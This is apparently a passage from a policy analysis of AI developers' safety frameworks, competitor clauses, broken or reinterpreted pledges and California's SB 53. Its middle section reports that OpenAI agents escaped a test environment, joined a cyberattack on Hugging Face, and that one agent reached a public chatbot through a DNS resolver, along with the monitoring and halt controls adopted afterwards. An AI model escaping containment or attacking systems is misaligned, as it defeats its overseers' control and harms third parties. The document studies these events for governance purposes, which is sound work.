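OpenAI's clause is narrower than a promise to stay safe "unless a competitor proceeds". If a rival were careless about cybersecurity, OpenAI still could not weaken its protections against biological weapons. The public would also know that OpenAI had used the clause, which makes it a mild version of the costly escape clauses that trade economists recommend. And because OpenAI has to confirm what its rival did, the safeguards stay in place if it is unsure. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, uncertainty favours release, because Anthropic has to delay a model only if it has strong evidence about its competitors.

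The last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival releases a comparable model whose filter blocks only 50. OpenAI could lower its figure to 51 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because OpenAI could argue that anyone planning an attack would already be using the rival's model. If the rival then improved its filter, OpenAI's model would become the easier one to misuse, but OpenAI named no date or event that would require it to restore its safeguards.

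Competitors can also affect the decision when OpenAI's safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. One factor the group considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. None of the four conditions applies to this judgement, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model was already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had done so.

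### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. But the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", so it could release a model that the group wanted to hold back. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions.

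Leadership also had the final say in 2023, though the board could reverse its decisions. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this power because it gave the board an option other than firing the chief executive. He also asked how anyone could be sure that the board would hear about a decision in time and that its veto would work.

The group must "strive" to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which discourages it from recommending a long delay. The group can ask for outside testing, but OpenAI promises such testing only if it thinks a model warrants it and, for capability tests, only "when available and feasible".

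Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, but not the group's recommendation. If leaders overruled the group, staff might find out without the public knowing.

The staff who supply the evidence also matter. In 2023 OpenAI assigned the testing and forecasting to a dedicated Preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

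### Google DeepMind and Meta

METR compared the first safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready, the company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. The company could therefore respond to a worrying result by testing again instead of pausing.

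Google DeepMind weakened this wording in February 2025. Under the revised framework, its response to such a model "may involve" a hold. The company also described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Internal bodies, including its AGI Safety Council, review and approve the company's response to a model that reaches a warning level.

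This competitor clause is much looser than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind doesn't have to confirm that a particular rival has been careless, tell the public that it is relying on the clause, or stay safer than the rival. The condition is also easier to meet, because at least one developer will probably always lack similar safeguards, so Google DeepMind could invoke the clause from the first day. The company gave a serious reason for the clause: some protections do little for society if only one developer adopts them. That argument applies better to some safeguards than others. If five companies have models that could help make a biological weapon, protecting one of them from thieves may achieve little, but monitoring a model for attempts to escape protects people from that model whatever the other four companies do.

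Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, used blunter language. Meta would "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model that reached the high threshold until it had reduced the risk. Meta's senior decision-makers would review the assessment.

Two clauses qualified these duties. Meta promised to protect a critical model from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so it could cite cost to justify weaker security. More importantly, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it. The word "uniquely" therefore worked as a competitor clause,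 although the definition did not mention competitors.

OpenAI avoided this problem in its threshold for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. If a rival releases a dangerous model in 2026, the baseline does not change, and OpenAI's model still counts as High.

| Company | Main duty to hold back | How competitors can weaken it | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
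| OpenAI, 2023 | Deploy only at "medium" risk or below | No exception in the rule | Leadership, though the board could reverse it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No deployment at High until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Safeguards may fall, on four conditions | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Would "put on hold" development or deployment, or take other steps | No exception in the rule | Google DeepMind |
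| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Response "may involve" a hold | Adoption may depend on what others adopt | Internal bodies |
| Meta, 2025 | "Stop development" at critical if the risk remains | A danger may not count if it isn't unique to Meta's model | Senior decision-makers |

In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute accused four companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, of weakening or voiding their pledges to pause. But a company could still hold a model back under a framework that only permits it to, so the wording alone doesn't show what these companies would do. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provides some evidence.

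### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut it down, and in late July it paused AI training for two weeks, according to Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

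On 18 August, OpenAI explained its two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The pause covered reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The largest planned run was still on hold when the two weeks ended.

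The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. It sent queries through the resolver to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human review team received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

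| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra | An agent reached a public chatbot |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and testing of the most capable models, and their use with tools |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and some work on Astra under stricter controls | ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers |
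| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | 20 September to 1 October |
| Condition for restarting | OpenAI had tested and strengthened its research systems | OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap, and had attacked the system again to test it |

OpenAI reported that these pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Its leaders later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure and had an interest in presenting the pause as a sacrifice. Anthropic had also halted non-essential training after similar escapes, according to 北京商报, so OpenAI may have fallen behind less than if it had stopped alone.

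### Did the framework require them?

OpenAI's framework does not require it to stop training after an escape. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could have done this review while training continued.

The rule about Critical models fits better, but it doesn't explain the timing of the first pause. OpenAI says it determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Before then, it had responded to the Hugging Face attack by immediately pausing the use of its most advanced models in any research run that could execute code or reach the internet.

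In response to the determination, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. These measures show that crossing a threshold can change what a company does, but they are weaker evidence that the framework alone would have stopped the work, because the attack had already given OpenAI reason to rebuild its security.

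OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, although its rule for a Critical model is to halt further development. The framework's text supports arguments both for and against that decision. OpenAI can point out that in August it had found only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold, and that it had specified stricter controls, which are grounds for resuming work under the rule. A critic could answer that the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models merely forecast to reach Critical, and that controls OpenAI was still installing in August could not yet have minimised the risk.

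The case that the framework required the second pause is stronger. Astra had been officially Critical since 1 September, so OpenAI had to keep the risks of developing it sufficiently low. An agent's escape three weeks later was evidence that OpenAI's controls on research were not good enough. But OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its network controls, and it stopped work on its most capable models in general.

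The incidents therefore seem to have been the main reason for the pauses. Both pauses followed an escape within days, and OpenAI's plans for restarting were mainly about repairing the systems that had failed. The framework probably affected which work stayed on hold for longest. A clearer test of whether a qualified policy can bind a company would be a model that crossed a threshold when no attack was in the news and a rival was about to launch.

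In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But when it announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, it referred readers to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but because it didn't, it had to work out many of the rules for a Critical model after it already had one.

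### The rules that followed

Some of the rules OpenAI adopted in August are much more exact than the framework. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". This rule sets a trigger, a deadline and a default, which is to pause. Under the framework, by contrast, the safety group weighs all the evidence and leaders then decide.

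OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the framework itself. Constantin (2026) linked the revision to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that a system is safe. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn its new practices into rules.

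OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.

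These rules make it easier for OpenAI to stop a model, but OpenAI still decides when to do so. They deal mainly with escapes, the kind of failure it had just experienced. They would be less useful against a model that stayed inside its test environment but could teach a novice to make a biological weapon. For that risk, OpenAI still relies on its safety group to judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

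### Promises to stop if others stop

OpenAI's pauses did not depend on what its rivals did, but developers increasingly describe longer slowdowns as something they should do together. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs", backed by governments that would change companies' incentives and help them monitor one another. In a separate list of policy pledges, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". It also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but the pledges do not require OpenAI itself to stop at any particular point.

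A promise that depends on what others do can achieve more than an unconditional one. Suppose Larkspur, an invented developer, and one rival each choose whether to pause or race. If both race, each gets a benefit of 2. If both pause, each gets 4, because the world is safer. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

Larkspur won't promise to pause whatever happens, because it might end up with 0. A rival that believed the promise would race and collect 5. Promising to pause only as long as the rival does protects Larkspur and gives the rival a reason to cooperate. The rival now expects 2 from racing, because Larkspur would race too, and 4 from pausing, so it pauses and both are better off.

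For this to work, Larkspur must be able to find out what the rival is doing. If it catches secret racing with probability *q* and immediately responds by racing itself, the rival can expect

2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 3*q*

from cheating. That is more than the 4 it gets from pausing whenever *q* is less than one third. So in this example the monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to exist. Larkspur must also keep its word once the rival has paused, even though it could then get 5 by racing. A condition makes a promise safer to give, but it doesn't remove the temptation to break it.

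A pause condition is also harder to meet when it covers more rivals. If Larkspur will pause only when all five of its competitors do, and each has an independent 80% chance of pausing, the condition has only a 33% chance of being met. Requiring any four of the five would raise this to 74%, although the fifth company might then take the lead. If every company waits for the others to go first, none will pause, even if they all want to. A shared starting date would solve that problem.

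These conditions work only if the companies agree on what counts as a pause. During its September pause, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days but kept ChatGPT running. A rival that had promised to pause whenever OpenAI did could have argued either way about whether its promise applied. A company that wanted to keep racing could always point to some activity that a competitor had not stopped. The rival would also have learned of the pause only on 25 September, when OpenAI announced it with six days left.

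### Agreed limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a more definite arrangement on 30 November 2026. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind.

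Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. The sentence has no competitor clause, and they called it a commitment every leading developer should be willing to make. But it doesn't specify the point at which humans would lose control, so nobody could use the commitment to show that OpenAI ought to have stopped.

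The limits could supply that point if developers agreed on numbers. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that developers use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its own scores.

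Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

His last objection is especially relevant to OpenAI's recent history. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a precise limit on perplexity while expanding reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI thought it necessary to halt in both of its pauses.

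The measure still has an advantage over words such as "adequate" and "sufficient", because two competitors published comparable figures within two weeks of the first suggestion. Developers could also measure how well a model completes long tasks, or how much computing power went into its reinforcement learning, and treat the strictest result as the limit. This would make the limit harder to game but give developers more to dispute.

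Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for the first limit. They wrote that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is another vague standard. They also did not say who would check that developers complied or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a checker, *q* in the example above could be close to zero, and each company would have reason to suspect that the others were still racing.

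## When have companies reread or deleted a promise?

In 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without the safety report that critics thought they had promised. Google answered that its kind of release didn't need one yet, and OpenAI answered that its kind didn't need one at all. OpenAI had already reinterpreted a promise about computing power, and Google deleted its 2018 pledge on weapons.

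### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised this kind of report three times: at the White House in 2023, in a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies later that year, and at Seoul in 2024. The Seoul companies had also agreed to assess models before deploying them and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part.

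On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the release was "experimental". She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when it launched the finished product. Google had used the label before, describing Gemini 2.0 Pro as "an experimental model only" in its list of *Model cards*. But according to TIME, Google had offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi spoke.

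Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April it added 17 pages of test results, which showed significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

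In August, 63 UK parliamentarians signed a letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). They called the release a "troubling breach of trust" and argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment that way, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say who tests each model and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

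Whether Google broke a promise depends on which one a critic cites. The UK government's published text commits companies to report publicly on their models but sets no deadline, so a late report still satisfies it. Most readers would have expected the report by the time they could use the model, but Google never said it would publish by then.

It is also hard to show that Google broke the promise to assess models before deployment, because Google says it ran tests before the release. Google told TIME that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after releasing it. This does not clearly break the commitment, because the companies had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

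Google has the weakest defence on the promise to explain how outsiders take part. "If at all" lets a company answer that nobody outside was involved, but the company still has to answer. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether Google had submitted the model to British or American government testers, Google did not say. It named the British institute and three private testers only when TIME asked in August. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating the spirit of the testing promise but "explicitly" violating this one. Google could reply that it had promised to describe its process in general, not to list the testers of every model, but that reply is less convincing because it left a direct question unanswered for months.

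In July, an MP asked how British ministers assessed Google's compliance in this case. The minister, Feryal Clark, did not say whether Google had complied. She answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed a framework Google had recently published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

Google's later releases went better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates both the card and the model to November 2025, although a critic on Mowshowitz's blog complained that Google still had not named its external testers. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google gave its next major model to a small group of cybersecurity partners first, in September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October, with separate sections on independent testing for biological,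 cyber and manipulation risks. The criticism may have changed Google's behaviour even though Google never accepted it.

### GPT-4.1 and the moving frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, did better on many benchmarks. The company published a safety report for two of them, o3 and o4-mini, the same month.

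When asked to explain, OpenAI pointed to the scope definition in its 2023 White House commitments, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. That definition covers only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, which lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one would have to surpass.

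"Current" could mean at the time the companies signed or at the time of each release. If it means at signing, in July 2023, GPT-4.1 needed a report, because it was better than GPT-4. If it means at release, in April 2025, OpenAI is right that GPT-4.1 didn't need one, since the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available. The second reading is more natural, because under the first the promise would by now cover almost every new model, including small and cheap ones.

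OpenAI therefore has a better case than Google, because it relied on an exception in the text, whereas no such text mentions "experimental" releases. But the promise covered so little that a company with two lines of models could keep it without ever reporting on the weaker line, however many people used it.

Critics mainly complained that the weaker line still mattered. OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as a clear improvement on GPT-4o, scoring 10.5 percentage points higher on an instruction-following test. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI had found some risks in GPT-4o, all below the level at which it would withhold a model. Without a report, they added, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

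In its own test, the security company SplxAI set up GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as financial advisers with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic or allow misuse. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because SplxAI had written the instructions for the older model and got better results after spending four to five hours on new ones. The test also didn't cover weapons or the other catastrophic risks that OpenAI's safety framework addresses.

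OpenAI also cited that framework, which it revised the same month. The revised version requires an assessment only if OpenAI judges that a release has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing report addresses. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company had backed away from an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models (existing models adapted with extra training). He wrote that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, but that in either case OpenAI should say clearly what it had done.

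### A fifth of whose computing power?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It called the work superalignment and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute means computing power, which every team at an AI company competes for.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. They said it got far less, through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Quartz summarised reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. In May 2024 both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, as Goldman (2024) reported.

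One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never set clear terms for allocating the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. The phrase "secured to date" also limited the pledge to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and later had 400,000. The team would have 20,000 chips throughout on the generous reading, which is 5% of the later total, and 5,000 on the strict one, or 1.25%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's compute. That could just satisfy the strict reading if OpenAI's compute had grown fourfold. But the team existed for only about ten months, so growth probably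 explains only a small part of the gap.

Later in 2024, OpenAI wrote in a letter that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the whole company, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. Altman said the same in public. This new reading changed who was to receive the compute, and it is hard to reconcile with an announcement about the new team. It also made the promise almost impossible to check, because "safety work" can include a good deal of ordinary product testing and OpenAI published no accounts of its computing power.

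OpenAI probably broke this promise and reread it afterwards. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous insiders, some of whom may have had grievances, but several of them agreed with one another, and OpenAI has published no figures to contradict them.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's 2018 principles listed four "applications we will not pursue". Google drew up the principles after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and it let its Maven contract lapse. The pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles*.

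The heading was firm, but the items beneath it had qualifying clauses:

- **Harmful technologies:** Google ruled out those likely to cause "overall harm", but would accept a material risk where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it.
- **Weapons:** The ban covered technologies whose principal purpose or use was to injure people, which left room for selling the military office software or cybersecurity.
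- **Surveillance:** Google ruled out only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- **International law:** Google ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google also wrote that the list might evolve as it gained experience. This was an amendment clause, though a reader would more naturally have expected Google to add or adjust items than to remove all four.

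Google removed all four items on its list on 4 February 2025. The list was still online on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google replaced this list of things it would not do with a discretion clause about how it would act, promising "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) sets the new wording beside the old.

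When reporters asked for an explanation, Google referred them to a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). That is a reason for a company in a democracy to work with its armed forces, but it does not explain why Google also dropped the item on international law, which most democracies claim to respect. The American privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

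Google abandoned its weapons ban rather than breaking it, since nobody has shown that it built a weapon while the ban was in force. Google could have kept the surveillance item and argued about which norms were internationally accepted. The weapons item left less room for argument, because a company that helps aim a missile can hardly say that injury is not the purpose.

Other developers were also loosening their limits on military work. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers, but still forbade them to develop weapons with its models. That November, Meta let American defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, whose licence otherwise prohibited military use. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By then, a company that still refused military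 work was giving up more money than Google had in 2018, and fewer of its rivals were also refusing.

### Does the wording decide how a promise ends?

One hypothesis from these cases is that companies tend to reinterpret qualified promises and delete unqualified ones. A phrase such as "as appropriate" is easier to interpret loosely than "we will not". If the hypothesis is right, a promise's wording affects how a company departs from it more than whether it does.

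The table adds Anthropic's commitment to pause, which the company deleted in 2026.

| Promise | Wording that mattered | What the company did | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | No deadline, and "as appropriate" | Reread it | Governments and companies jointly |
| OpenAI: safety report for GPT-4.1 | Scope definition | Relied on one reading of it | Governments and companies jointly |
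| OpenAI: 20% of compute | A figure and a period, but unclear terms | Reread it, after apparently falling short | OpenAI |
| Google: no weapons or certain surveillance | Firm heading, qualified items, amendment clause | Deleted it | Google |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Firm promise, escape clause, amendment clause | Deleted it | Anthropic |

The first two cases fit the hypothesis, and so does Anthropic's if its opening promise counts for more than its footnotes. The compute pledge fits badly, because OpenAI reread it even though it had no "where feasible" and no exceptions. Google's list is mixed, because Google deleted loosely worded items along with the firm one. A company can also break a flat promise without rereading or deleting it, as Mistral did when it missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. Mistral couldn't reread a date, or delete a text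 it shared with 15 other companies.

That last point suggests another explanation that fits the table at least as well, which is that companies reread promises they can't withdraw by deleting the text. Google didn't control the text of the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI didn't control the text of the White House ones, so rereading was the only way either could quietly avoid its promise. Google and Anthropic did control the policies they deleted. OpenAI wrote the compute pledge itself, but in a dated announcement, and taking that down would not have withdrawn the promise.

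Whether a company rereads or deletes a promise may also depend on how long it needs to be free of it. Google needed a few weeks before it published a model card, and OpenAI wanted to skip one report, so a strained reading was enough. A company that wants to sell to armies for decades would have to defend such a reading with every contract, and may prefer to delete the promise and accept a week of bad headlines.

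Five cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could learn more by comparing firm and loose promises within a single company's policy, since those promises have the same author and are equally easy to delete. Anthropic's policy offers one such comparison, which counts slightly against the hypothesis. In 2025 the company wanted its security standard to cover fewer insiders, and it openly rewrote the scope definition when it might have reinterpreted the old one.

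### Costly promises that companies kept

Some companies have kept a promise even when it meant giving up possible business. In October 2018, four months after publishing its AI principles, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Google also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, and most observers expected Amazon to win, so Google probably gave up much less than $10 billion. Still, staff and critics could hold Google to the principles, and the ban on weapons work lasted more than six years.

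Anthropic faced clearer consequences in early 2026, when it refused to drop two flat limits on how the American military could use its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. During the same weeks, Anthropic deleted its promise to pause.

So an unqualified promise can last even when keeping it is expensive. The two limits on military use may have lasted because they were narrow. Anthropic could refuse two uses and keep selling its models for everything else, whereas a pause would have stopped its main business. Its employees and many customers also supported the refusal, so backing down would have hurt the company too.

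### Why the known cases mislead

All four of the main cases became known because somebody complained. Journalists noticed that a document was missing, insiders talked after their bosses resigned, or a reporter compared a web page with an older copy. Companies that kept similar promises are missing because they gave nobody a reason to write about them. The cases can therefore show how promises fail, but not how often they do.

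Chance and convenience also affect which companies get caught. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too but had focused on Google because DeepMind's London headquarters was close by. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February. xAI released Grok 4 in July and still had no report for it in late August. Google was not the worst offender of the three, although letters from parliamentarians would make it look that way.

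Deletions are also much easier to spot than rereadings. Anyone can compare two versions of a web page, but if a company decides in a meeting that weak safeguards are "adequate", outsiders may never hear of it. In a hypothetical set of 100 promises that come under pressure, companies keep 60, reread 25 and delete 15. If outsiders notice only five of the rereadings but 14 of the deletions, they would wrongly conclude that companies delete promises more often than they reread them.

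If companies mostly reinterpret their qualified promises, as the hypothesis predicts, most failures to keep them are hidden. To correct for this bias, researchers would have to list promises on the day companies make them and check every one on a fixed date, as EggTrack does for cage-free egg pledges.

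## What changes when the law holds a company to its own words?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. Each company still writes its own framework, so whether it promises "adequate safeguards" or "a filter that blocks 99 of 100 attempts" now affects its legal risk as well as its reputation.

A public promise is rarely a contract, because the public usually gives nothing in return for it. It can still have legal effect if a statute requires the company to follow it, or if a court finds that the company used it to mislead customers or investors. A company may also copy the promise into a contract with a customer, who can then sue if the company breaks it.

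### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text in an online archive of AI laws. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

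Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

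The law requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside testers, but lets the company choose each approach. If Larkspur, the invented developer, wrote that it would use outside testers "where Larkspur considers this appropriate", it would have covered the subject without committing to any outside testing.

A company may also rewrite its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. Larkspur could weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new text and its reasons on 31 March. A prosecutor might argue that the old text still applied on 2 March because it was the only published version, but the statute does not say which text applies before the new one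 is published.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework might avoid a penalty for saying it complied but still owe one for failing to comply.

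Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Outsiders who spot a violation can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation, which matters because they can see how a company applies a word like "adequate".

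The law closes some of the gaps that Google and OpenAI relied on in 2025, when each released a model without a safety report. A large developer must now publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and say how much it involved outside evaluators, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so calling a release to hundreds of millions of people "experimental" would probably not exempt it. The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so OpenAI could no longer argue that a model like GPT-4.1 was exempt because the industry had better ones.

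New York and the European Union have taken a similar approach. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, also relies largely on frameworks that companies write themselves. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The code is more demanding about content. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers, decide in advance what risk they will accept, and use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or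 €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

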